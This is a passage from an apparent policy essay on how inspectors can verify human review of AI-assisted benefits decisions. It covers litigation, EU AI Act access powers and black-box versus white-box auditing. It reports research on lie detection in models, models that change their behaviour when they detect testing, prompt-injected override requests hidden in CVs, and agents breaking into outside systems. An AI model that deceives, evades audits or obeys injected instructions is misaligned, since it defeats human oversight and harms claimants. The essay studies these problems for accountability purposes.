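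This is the only one of these disputes in which an outsider is known to have partly examined the system. An expert for the teachers saw more of the code than any teacher could, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. The ruling didn't depend on finding a fault in the code, and the judge rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use at all.

The judge also declined to make SAS publish its method. If a secret algorithm prevents a fair hearing, the judge wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy while "leaving the trade secrets intact". The district might therefore be unable to dismiss people on the basis of SAS's secret method.

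The parties settled in October 2017, before trial. The district, which had already stopped using EVAAS, agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores they couldn't verify and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. Because of the settlement, no higher court tested the reasoning. The constitutional argument also works only against public bodies. But if an American benefits agency couldn't explain a refusal because the model's foreign developer wouldn't disclose the method, the claimant could still argue that the agency shouldn't have relied on the model.

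### When missing evidence counts against someone

A court draws an adverse inference when it concludes that missing evidence would probably have hurt the party that should have produced it. This can help a claimant who suspects rubber-stamping but can't see the agency's records.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues that English courts can already do this when a hospital or company fails to preserve or disclose information about an AI system it controls. The patient normally has to prove negligence, and English courts have become less willing to shift that burden to hospitals. In Berz's view, a defendant shouldn't be in a stronger position because its system is opaque.

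English courts don't draw an adverse inference from missing evidence alone. The claimant generally needs some evidence on the point, even if weak, and the other side can avoid the inference by giving a good reason why the evidence is missing. If a claimant shows that the agency refused a claim 12 seconds after the file arrived, and the agency can't produce the log for that day, a judge could reasonably infer that nobody read the file. If the claimant offers only a general distrust of automated decisions, the missing log probably won't be enough.

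The reason for the gap also matters. An agency that deleted its logs after receiving a complaint is in a much worse position than one whose software never recorded which files caseworkers opened. In American federal courts, when a party loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit, the court can presume they were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Careless record-keeping can lead only to milder measures.

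Evidence held by the foreign developer poses an even harder problem. If a court asks why the model misread a payslip, the agency can fairly answer that it never controlled the model's weights and shouldn't be blamed for their absence. That answer doesn't excuse a missing record of how long the caseworker spent on the claim, because the agency could have recorded that itself.

The GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they process data lawfully. Uber failed to substantiate its account of the human review, so its defeat didn't require an adverse inference. Requiring deployers to prove their review helps claimants more than an adverse inference does, because claimants don't have to show that a particular record once existed.

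### Why careful but ineffective review is harder to challenge

The disputes concern different parts of the claim that a human reviewed the decision.

| Dispute | What was in doubt | Most useful evidence | Inspection of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2023 | Whether reviewers did more than confirm the software's result | No explanation of their role and no contact with three drivers | None |
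| Uber, 2026 | Whether a person acted | How accounts were blocked | None described in the regulators' summaries |
| Foodinho | Whether riders could get a person to intervene | The company's procedures and messages | The Garante studied the platform, but the finding didn't depend on its internals |
| SCHUFA | Whether banks decided independently of the score | How often low scores led to refusal | None |
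| Cigna | Whether doctors had time to review | Numbers of refusals and review times | None |
| UnitedHealth | Whether staff could depart from the prediction | Policy documents and the alleged 1 per cent target | None behind the rulings so far |
| Houston | Whether anyone could check the score | The district's own admissions | Limited access for one expert |

In all of these cases, procedures, staffing figures and testimony were enough to call the human role into question. The cases are also unusually clear. People sue when a company closes their account without a conversation, and journalists write about doctors spending 1.2 seconds on a claim because nobody can defend that as a medical review. An insurer whose doctors spent three minutes on each claim and still missed most of the errors would be much less likely to end up in court.

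None of the rulings measured how many mistakes reviewers caught. The Los Angeles caseworkers who followed a chatbot's wrong suggestions had read the questions, had time to answer and were free to disagree. Their review would look genuine if judged by the evidence in these disputes. So would the review of a benefits caseworker who phones the claimant, spends nine minutes on the file and then accepts a wrong recommendation. The Amsterdam court accepted the fourth driver's interview without having to decide whether it improved the decision.

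## Which parts of the duty cannot be checked without access to the model?

If the developer's instructions wrongly describe the model as reliable on irregular earnings, a careful caseworker may spend nine minutes on the wrong pages of the file and accept a wrong recommendation. The agency's records would show a diligent review, and an inspector could find the fault only by learning how reliably the model handles such earnings.

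Most of the agency's five claims don't raise this problem.

| What the agency claims | Evidence that needs no access to the model | What depends on the model | Is black-box access enough for that part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person acted | Decision logs, rosters, watching reviewers work | Nothing | Not needed |
| They had authority to disagree | Job rules, targets, what happened to people who overrode | Nothing | Not needed |
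| They had enough time and the relevant information | Time per claim, files opened, the developer's instructions | Whether the stated limits and error rates are true, and whether explanations reflect how the model reached its output | Largely for error rates, only partly for rare faults and explanations |
| They judged independently | Seeded test cases, judgments recorded before the output appeared | Very little, because the inspector can write the wrong recommendations | Not needed |
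| An override or a stop would have worked | Payment records, practice drills | Whether the model obeys, if the stop is an instruction to the model | It can expose a failure but not rule one out |

Evidence about the model is also useful only if it concerns the version the reviewers were using, which is hard to establish no matter what kind of access is available.

### Procedures and systems

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's requirements into checks an assessor could carry out. It calls a check a "control" if it examines a process or safeguard, and a "test" if it measures how the system behaves. Each check has one or more targets: the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product (the system in use).

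The seven listed checks for human oversight are all controls, and none targets the model. Two concern only procedures (whether the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements and keeps tamper-evident logs). Three concern only the system in use (whether users can consent to the AI, adjust it and switch it off). The remaining two, on manual override and on operators' ability to supervise, concern both procedures and the system in use.

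This supports the sorting above, although Buscemi and colleagues don't present their list as exhaustive. None of its seven items is a test, so an agency could arguably pass them all without anyone measuring whether its caseworkers catch errors. Seeded test cases would measure this, and they don't require access to the model either.

Buscemi and colleagues list some tests that target the model under headings other than human oversight. They put the accuracy of confidence scores under technical robustness and explanations under transparency. A caseworker relies on both the scores and the explanations, so an assessor who used only the human-oversight list would miss part of what makes oversight possible.

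But some checks can test the model without looking inside it. If the benefits model's score is supposed to be the probability that a claim is invalid, about 80 per cent of the claims that score 0.8 should turn out to be invalid. The agency's files contain the scores and, for properly investigated claims, the outcomes.

### Are the stated limits and error rates true?

Suppose the developer states that the model is wrong on 2 per cent of claims. An inspector with black-box access could test this by submitting 500 typical claims that experts have already decided. If the developer's figure were correct, about 10 of the model's recommendations should be wrong. If 25 were wrong, the figure would be very hard to believe, because a model with a 2 per cent error rate would make that many errors in fewer than one in a thousand such tests.

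The inspector may not need to query the model, because the agency's log already contains the model's recommendations on real claims. Black-box access is more useful for situations that seldom appear in the log. An inspector who doubts the instructions on irregular earnings can write 200 test claims of that kind in a week instead of waiting for real ones to arrive.

A developer's figure can also be correct for the model but wrong for the agency's system. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four language models assess 210 CVs for 14 jobs and asked for the judgment in six ways. Numerical scores generally distinguished better-qualified candidates more reliably than pass-or-fail decisions did. When the models compared two CVs, their order affected the choice. Roy and colleagues therefore treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system. An inspector should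 likewise send test claims through the agency's own software and settings.

Rare faults are harder to find. An inspector would need about 30,000 random test claims to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects one claim in 10,000. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* explains why white-box access makes the search more efficient. An auditor with the weights can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that cause a failure. This works better for images than for text, because a word, unlike a pixel, can't change by a tiny amount.

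Black-box access can therefore show that a stated error rate is wrong or that the developer left out a weakness, but not that the list of weaknesses is complete.

### Do explanations reflect how the model decided?

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that didn't. A caseworker will struggle most to spot incomplete explanations, because everything in them may be true.

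*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such omissions in seven language models that decided on job interviews, loans and university places. The paper's software proposes a factor that might affect the decisions, writes pairs of applications that differ in that factor, and counts how often the decision flips in each direction. It then checks whether the factor appears as a reason in the model's written reasoning.

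Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, approved 3.7 percentage points more loan applications when a sentence linked the applicant to a minority religion. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4 per cent of its responses cited religion. In one pair of applications, its responses described a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and accepted the same ratio in the other.

A human reviewer would have almost no chance of noticing this. They see one application and a reason about debt, and the debt figure matches the file. Arcuschin and colleagues found the pattern with only black-box access, but their method can miss factors the software doesn't propose.

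Reviewers have a better chance of spotting unsound explanations. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave small open models factual questions with several possible answers and a short profile of each answer, then asked what was missing from the profile of an answer they had rejected. In about 32 per cent of the specific rejections, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. A caseworker could catch the equivalent error by opening the file and finding the payslip listed as missing.

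Rastogi also tested whether the stated reason affected the choice, by adding the missing fact to the profile and asking again. In a run with three models and four options, cases where only the relevant fact changed the model's choice outnumbered cases where only an irrelevant sentence did by 3.57 to 1. The effect wasn't statistically significant with three other models, or with six options. An inspector could run the same test at the benefits agency by adding the payslip and resubmitting the claim, but the mixed results suggest that one trial would prove little.

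Checking explanations in bulk may be impractical. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study explanations that hold only for cases similar to the one decided, such as "claimants like this one are refused if their savings exceed £16,000". They prove that an auditor who sees only a sample of decisions and explanations can need an impractically large sample, because so few other cases fall under each explanation. If claimants "like this one" must match on 20 yes-or-no facts, and each fact halves the pool, only about one claim in a million qualifies, and the benefits agency would receive one roughly every 870 working days.

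The proof assumes that the auditor can't choose the cases. An inspector who can write claims could keep those 20 facts fixed and vary the savings, which should make a single explanation much easier to test. That still wouldn't test every explanation the agency uses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only solution is an independent auditor with more access to the model.

More access wouldn't settle whether a model's explanation is true either, at least with the methods that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* reviewed in 2024. It found that white-box tools gave better evidence of what a model represents internally, but called them imperfect. Roy and colleagues, who found that models' decisions often diverged from their stated justifications, say that their audit doesn't establish what the model computed. For now, it is easier to show that an explanation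 is false than to certify that it is true.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

Even an inspector with the weights can't be sure that they belong to the model that refused a claim, because a developer could hand over one model and run another.

A company that hosts a model can save money by quietly sending some requests to a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this that uses only the returned text. The auditor sends 200 prompts, runs the advertised model on their own computer, and calculates how unlikely each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest hosts use different settings, which tend to make all the answers more or less likely together, so the method corrects for that shift and counts the answers that remain very unlikely.

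When a substitute answered 10 per cent of requests, the test had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged honest hosts in at most 6.9 per cent of simulated audits. The 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents.

The benefits agency couldn't use this method, because its auditor would need the foreign developer's weights. The method also almost always missed one substitute, the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with default settings. Even when that release answered a quarter of the requests, the chance of detection was only 7 per cent. A switch between neighbouring releases is a likely kind of change at a benefits agency, and it could alter who gets paid.

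The agency can still find out that something has changed without having the weights. It could record the model's answers to a fixed set of invented claims in January, then resend the claims every week and compare the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a form of this comparison that uses few tokens and requires no special access.

Such monitoring seems worthwhile because undisclosed changes are pervasive, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which reports hourly checks on 189 hosted models from 10 companies over more than four months. Its method costs about 14 cents a year per model, but it needs the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, and some services return only text.

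An agency that detects a change in the model can't tell from that alone whether the new version is worse. If nobody recorded the earlier version's answers, the agency also has nothing to compare the new ones with, and it depends on the developer having kept accurate version records.

### Would a stop command work?

The benefits agency can stop its rented model by no longer sending it claims, so an inspector can watch a drill without the developer's help.

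Under technical robustness, Buscemi and colleagues list chaos engineering, a more demanding technique in which testers deliberately cause faults to see how a system copes. Cutting the agency's connection to the model for an hour would show whether the manual process still works, which a written contingency plan can't do. The inspector would have to plan this carefully, because a failed test could delay real payments.

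The answer is different if "stop" is an instruction that the model itself has to follow. Roy and colleagues tested a similar control by having unauthorised users ask models to override screening decisions. Without clear safeguards in the prompt, the models complied about 65 per cent of the time. Explicit permission rules, kept separate from the other text, reduced this to 1 per cent. For requests hidden inside CVs, the rate fell from about 96 per cent to just under 6 per cent.

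Those are large improvements, but a stop command that fails once in a hundred attempts is a weak safeguard. Black-box tests could find situations in which the command fails, but no finite number of tests could show that it always works. It is safer to put the stop outside the model, for example by cancelling the access key that the agency's software uses to reach it. An inspector can then check the stop without knowing how the model works.

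### What does deeper access add?

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much an audit improves with deeper access, more queries or more computing power. The simulated auditors were small neural networks, each trained for one audit task, with network size representing computing power. Their access ranged from the audited model's final answer alone, to its raw score or word probabilities, to its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation).

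Goyal and colleagues tested a fairness audit in which the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. They trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and allowed the auditor 4 to 100 queries per estimate. For auditors with at least 10,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. If the true gap was 0.20, an error of 0.10 could mean reporting 0.10 or 0.30, so the extra queries made a considerable difference.

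This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which are visible from outside. An inspector who wants to know whether the benefits model recommends refusing women more often than men should ask for more test claims before asking for the weights.

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could detect falsified answers. In tests on 1,500 other small models, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a similar input that had produced the opposite answer. They measured success with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the auditor gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC isn't the percentage of answers the auditor classifies correctly, and it doesn't establish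 how high a suspicion score must be to justify an accusation.

Auditors who saw only the model's predictions scored about 0.50, no matter how many queries or how much computing power they had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, and access to the hidden layer closest to the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input added 0.05, perhaps because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. These gains bring the average to only about 0.69. That average includes auditors with very little data, but it suggests that seeing inside a model does not guarantee catching a dishonest developer.

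The remaining task was to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered incorrectly about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less.

| What the lie detector had | Average AUROC |
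|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

These detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user has stated a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie it was close to chance in two of the models, at 0.47 and 0.49. More training data often made the results on new lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which is absent when a model deceives for another reason. An inspector checking whether a benefits model was misleading caseworkers would face the same problem, because they would have no collection of known lies of the right kind to train a detector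 on.

The study by Goyal and colleagues is better evidence of which resource matters than of how well a real audit would perform. Its small models took only five inputs. In the first two tasks, the auditors trained on more than 1,000 models for which the researchers knew the right answers, whereas an inspector usually faces one model and doesn't know the answer. Some reported results are the best of 64 runs. The study also didn't test access to weights or training data, and it used benchmark conversations instead of a realistic deployment. None of the tasks involved a human reviewer.

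### The argument from 2024

In 2024, outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published that year, argued that this access couldn't support general conclusions about a model, partly because the results depend on which questions the auditor chooses. An auditor also couldn't separate the model from the filters around it, and a developer who knew the test questions could correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

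One of its examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An outside auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' politics can only collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal activations reveal the user's politics. If they don't, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics.

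The fairness result from Goyal and colleagues counts against a general rule that deeper access makes a better audit, but it doesn't refute the 2024 paper, which was mostly about hidden failures. Outside auditors can easily estimate an average but will have more trouble finding a fault that appears in only a few unusual cases. For human review, I expect the 2024 paper's case for access to development and deployment documents to matter more than its case for access to the weights, since an internal test report might already contain the finding that the model misreads irregular earnings.

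Outsiders still can't count on black-box access, even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues recount that when autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices and couldn't query the main model involved.

### When the developer knows about the audit

A company can also adapt to an audit as it happens. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators' searches returned fewer scams as a result, although Meta hadn't introduced systematic checks on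 advertisers.

A few false answers can change the result of a fairness audit. In an audit of 200 women and 200 men, changing one answer moves the approval rate for that person's group by half a percentage point. If the gap between the two groups' rates is one point over the limit, the developer can pass by changing two of the 400 answers.

An auditor can include some queries to which they already know the model's true answer. But with five such queries, the auditor would detect those two changes only about 2 per cent of the time under Godinot and colleagues' formula, even if each query had an 80 per cent chance of going unrecognised. Godinot and colleagues propose using cryptography to hide which answers count, so a developer would have to falsify many more.

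If the developer controls the auditor's only channel to the model, sending more queries doesn't help. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor in this position can't detect any manipulation that makes the answers meet the fairness threshold. This is consistent with the score of 0.50 that Goyal and colleagues found for auditors who saw only predictions.

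Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose comparing the audit answers with a second source that the developer doesn't control. This source doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. In their experiment, it inferred people's gender from their names with 94.2 per cent accuracy, and comparing it with the audit answers for 127 of the 750 queries gave a 70 per cent chance of detecting the manipulation.

The benefits agency's log is a good second source because it contains the model's recommendations on real claims, made when the developer had no particular reason to expect an audit. The inspector can resubmit a sample of those claims through whatever channel the developer provides for audits. If the answers are consistently more generous than the logged recommendations, the developer has either updated the model or tailored its answers for the audit, and should have to explain which.

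The inspector could also send invented claims through the agency's ordinary connection, where they would be hard to distinguish from the other 1,200 that day. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) adds that a dishonest company will try to make its answers look plausible to the auditor as well as fair, which is a reason to keep the expected answers secret.

All of this depends on the agency being willing to help catch the developer. It won't work if the agency built the model itself, or if a bad result would hurt them both. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) also considers the case where an auditor sides with the company, in which case a second source helps only if someone else checks it.

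### The deployer's missing evidence

An honest deployer can have a problem similar to the inspector's. Suppose the agency refuses a claim in January and has to defend the decision at an appeal in October. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Its software typically records what went into the AI service and what came out, but often omits the model's version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the settings, and any rules applied to the output afterwards.

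A missing setting can make a decision impossible to reconstruct. For example, a model might give a claim a risk score of 0.71 when the agency's software recommends refusing anything above 0.70. The agency then raises the threshold to 0.75 without keeping a record of the old one. If the log contains only the recommendation, a later rerun might recommend payment, and nobody could tell whether the model or the threshold had changed.

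The agency can prevent this problem by saving its prompt and thresholds with every decision, which takes little effort. But it can't record which version of the weights processed the claim in January, or whether the developer had changed its own hidden instructions to the model, because only the developer has that information.

These gaps matter most when the recommendation was the real reason for the refusal. If the caseworker gave "high risk score" as the reason, the agency can't explain the decision without the developer. If the caseworker instead found £20,000 in an undeclared savings account and recorded the page of the bank statement, the agency can defend the refusal even if nobody can reproduce the score.

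## How can an inspector obtain access to a model, or verify facts without seeing it?

In the EU, a national authority can demand most of the evidence that only a developer holds, but it can get source code only as a last resort. *Article 74* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text as amended in July 2026, gives this power to market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products meet EU rules. Where their task requires it, they get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and test data. If the benefits model's instructions call it reliable on irregular earnings, for example, an inspector could count the freelance claims in the test data and might find only eleven.

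To obtain source code, the authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system conforms to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and it must have exhausted testing and other checks based on the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient. An inspector who suspects that caseworkers never open the files could hardly meet the first condition, because the code doesn't show what caseworkers do. An inspector who suspects that the override button does nothing might meet it, but would have to test the button first to satisfy the second condition.

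Article 74 mentions source code but not weights. The program that runs a neural network can be short and reveal little about how it treats claimants, so a developer could hand over the code and withhold the weights, which matter more. The authority might argue that its general powers to demand technical information also cover the weights. No court is known to have ruled on this.

The EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019 also gives authorities powers that include acquiring product samples under a cover identity, which Article 74 allows them to do remotely. For a rented model, that could mean opening an ordinary customer account and sending test claims through it, so the developer wouldn't know which customer to give special treatment. These powers also apply to deployers, so the same authority can ask the benefits agency for its decision logs.

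*Article 77* of the Act gives bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, a less direct route. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system has infringed someone's rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing, with their close involvement.

### General-purpose models

Many deployers use tools built on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers over these models. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model to assess compliance when the developer's information isn't enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code", and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

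*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows an access request to cover weights, source code, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access may include everything the developer's own employees have. The European Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for a company to adapt during an audit. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

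But Article 92 concerns the duties of model developers, so it gives the AI Office no reason to ask whether four caseworkers read 1,200 claims. A national inspector who could not finish examining the agency's system without information about the underlying model would have to ask the AI Office for it. Before the July 2026 amendments, Article 75(3), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gave the office 30 days to supply whatever information it considered relevant. The inspector would therefore receive only the facts about the model that the office selected, without access to the model itself.

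The amendments also gave the AI Office powers over the AI systems it supervises directly. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the office can enter business premises in the EU, order companies to give access to their systems and explain them, and make them preserve data. The benefits model might not be covered, because CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists certain high-risk systems among the exceptions to the office's exclusive authority.

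The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. The office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

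As of early December 2026, the Commission is not publicly known to have used Article 92 to access a model, and no national authority is known to have demanded source code under Article 74. The lack of known demands for source code means little, since the requirements that the code would help to assess don't apply until December 2027.

### Who would inspect in Hungary?

Hungary set up its enforcement system early, through Act LXXV of 2025 and Government Decree 344/2025. Most of the Act took effect on 1 December 2025, according to CADE's *Hungary's AI implementation law enters into force*.

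The law firm CMS explains that the decree made the Minister of Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority for AI. The minister can stop unlawful conduct, impose fines up to the AI Act's maximum, or settle a case by written agreement. The National Accreditation Authority deals with the bodies that certify AI systems, and the central bank inspects systems that financial institutions use to provide their services. If another regulator already supervises a sector, that regulator decides the case but must first get the minister's opinion on whether the system complies with the Act.

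If the benefits agency were Hungarian, a dispute over one refused claim could therefore involve at least two authorities. The minister would examine whether the system lets caseworkers override it, and the data protection authority would examine whether the refusal was solely automated under the GDPR. CMS says it is unclear how the rule on expert opinions applies to data protection cases, so the authority best placed to question the caseworkers might have no settled way to get technical help. The minister would also be inspecting another part of the same government, which raises a question about independence.

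Hungarian jurisdiction covers any AI system whose output is used in Hungary, wherever the developer is based. Collecting a fine abroad may still be difficult, although the AI Act will require foreign developers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU, much as Vietnam requires a local contact. No Hungarian inspection of human review is publicly known.

### Two judgments on secrecy

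A claimant has no market surveillance powers, but may have a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered how far a company can cite trade secrets to refuse an explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet used an automated assessment to rate CK as not creditworthy enough.

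The court held that CK was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't use either. Telling someone how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. For example, the benefits agency could tell a claimant that the model would have recommended payment if their savings had been £3,000 lower. An inspector could check that statement by resubmitting the claim with the lower figure.

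If a company believes the information includes a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the claimant's interest against the company's. A national law can't rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is stricter than Colorado's exception, which lets a developer withhold a secret if it discloses that it is doing so.

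The judgment has two weaknesses for a claimant whose benefits decision came from a rented model. The right is limited to solely automated decisions, as the fourth Uber driver found. The duty also falls on the organisation responsible for the claimant's data, here the agency, which may have nothing to give the court if it never obtained the relevant information from the foreign developer.

Spain's Supreme Court went further in September 2025, in a case about BOSCO, the government software that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio, a Spanish nonprofit that campaigns for open government, had found that the program wrongly refused some eligible people and asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed.

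The Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access to the code. It held that neither objection automatically outweighs the public's interest in understanding a program that determines people's social rights. It also accepted that outside scrutiny can help find security weaknesses.

But BOSCO was an easier case than the benefits agency's would be. The state controlled the code, and the program applied fixed rules that a competent reader could compare with the law. The agency's model belongs to a foreign company, and its code would explain little without the weights. The judgment could be more useful for the agency's own software around the model. That code would show the score above which the agency recommends refusal, which claims get only 30 seconds of review, and whether a caseworker can approve a whole page with one click.

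### Access by agreement

A contract can give an inspector access or information that the law doesn't, if the buyer asks for it before signing. Under Canada's directive, federal departments must secure a right to test proprietary software. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that US federal agencies buying large language models have had to request evaluation results and other documents from vendors since March 2026. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that American public law, including procurement law, already authorizes much more rigorous evaluation.

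A good contract would address the gaps in the benefits agency's evidence. The developer would attach a version number to every recommendation, give notice before changing the model, and keep each old version usable until the appeal period ended. It would also disclose its internal test results on benefit claims and accept test claims from any inspector with legal authority over the agency. The developer should find these terms easier to accept because none of them requires it to show anyone the weights.

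The agency may still have little bargaining power, since a developer with thousands of customers won't readily keep an old model running for one of them. The agency could instead run a model with public weights on its own servers. It would then control the version and could let an inspector examine the weights, but it would have to pay for the computers and might still know little about the training data.

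Independent auditors can also work under contract with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. It finds that even the best current assessments use too little non-public information of the kind that auditors in more established industries routinely see.

Some evaluators work inside the company. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, describes "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders get employee-like access to models, staff and documents for an extended period. The AI Office will hold a workshop on it in January 2027 to discuss questions including how long evaluators should stay, who resolves disputes over what they may examine, and on what grounds a company may redact their findings. Redaction matters a great deal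 to a benefits inspector, who would probably depend on the published report. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) says that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. But these arrangements are aimed at dangerous capabilities, and an embedded evaluator may never look at payslips.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". OpenAI supported both laws. BSA, the software trade association, opposed them because they would create a Californian regime while national and international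 standards were still developing.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 defined a covered audit as an examination of an AI system or model, either for compliance with state law or against an advanced safety standard. The enacted laws, as Xinhua describes them, define it as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. The later wording seems to suit audits of human review better, since staffing and override procedures are internal controls. But Xinhua mentions no duty on developers to open their models to these auditors, so the laws appear to settle who may call themselves an auditor without specifying what an auditor may see.

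### Why developers refuse, and what inspectors can answer

Theft is the developers' most serious worry. Anyone who copies the weights has the product, and Mills reports that developers don't think any contract fully protects them. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, consulted 39 experts on the risks of each kind of access and ways to reduce them. An inspector can reply that examining weights doesn't require a copy of them. Experts can work on the developer's premises or through a monitored connection, and EU officials have a legal duty of confidentiality. For human review, the better reply is usually that the inspector doesn't need the weights, because test claims, version records and internal test reports would answer most questions about the benefits model.

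Cost is a weaker objection, on the published evidence. Mills cites a survey for ACT, a trade association for app developers. The survey estimated that European and British technology start-ups each lose an average of €94,000 to €322,000 a year because regulation delays their AI launches. This industry estimate covers the cost of delay and is almost no guide to the cost of an audit. But a small developer with 50 public customers could reasonably object to 50 separate inspections, and regulators could meet that objection by sharing one set of results.

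Developers can also argue that black-box tests give an inspector enough information. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) disputes this for tests of dangerous behaviour such as deception, because models increasingly detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from deeper access, but the concern is well founded. It applies less to a benefits inspector, who can use real claims from last month's log as test cases.

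### Fixing the version with a commitment

Inspectors may be able to verify some facts about a model without the organisation revealing it. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, made an early case for this. It argued that disclosing source code is not sufficient for accountability, because experts often can't predict from code how a program will behave and the published code may not be the code that ran. It also argued that disclosure isn't necessary, because cryptography can let an organisation prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule.

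The simplest of these tools is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. In January, the developer would compute a 64-character digital fingerprint of the file containing the model's weights and settings, using the same kind of fingerprint that protects a decision log from later changes. It would keep the file and give the inspector the fingerprint, from which nobody can work out the weights.

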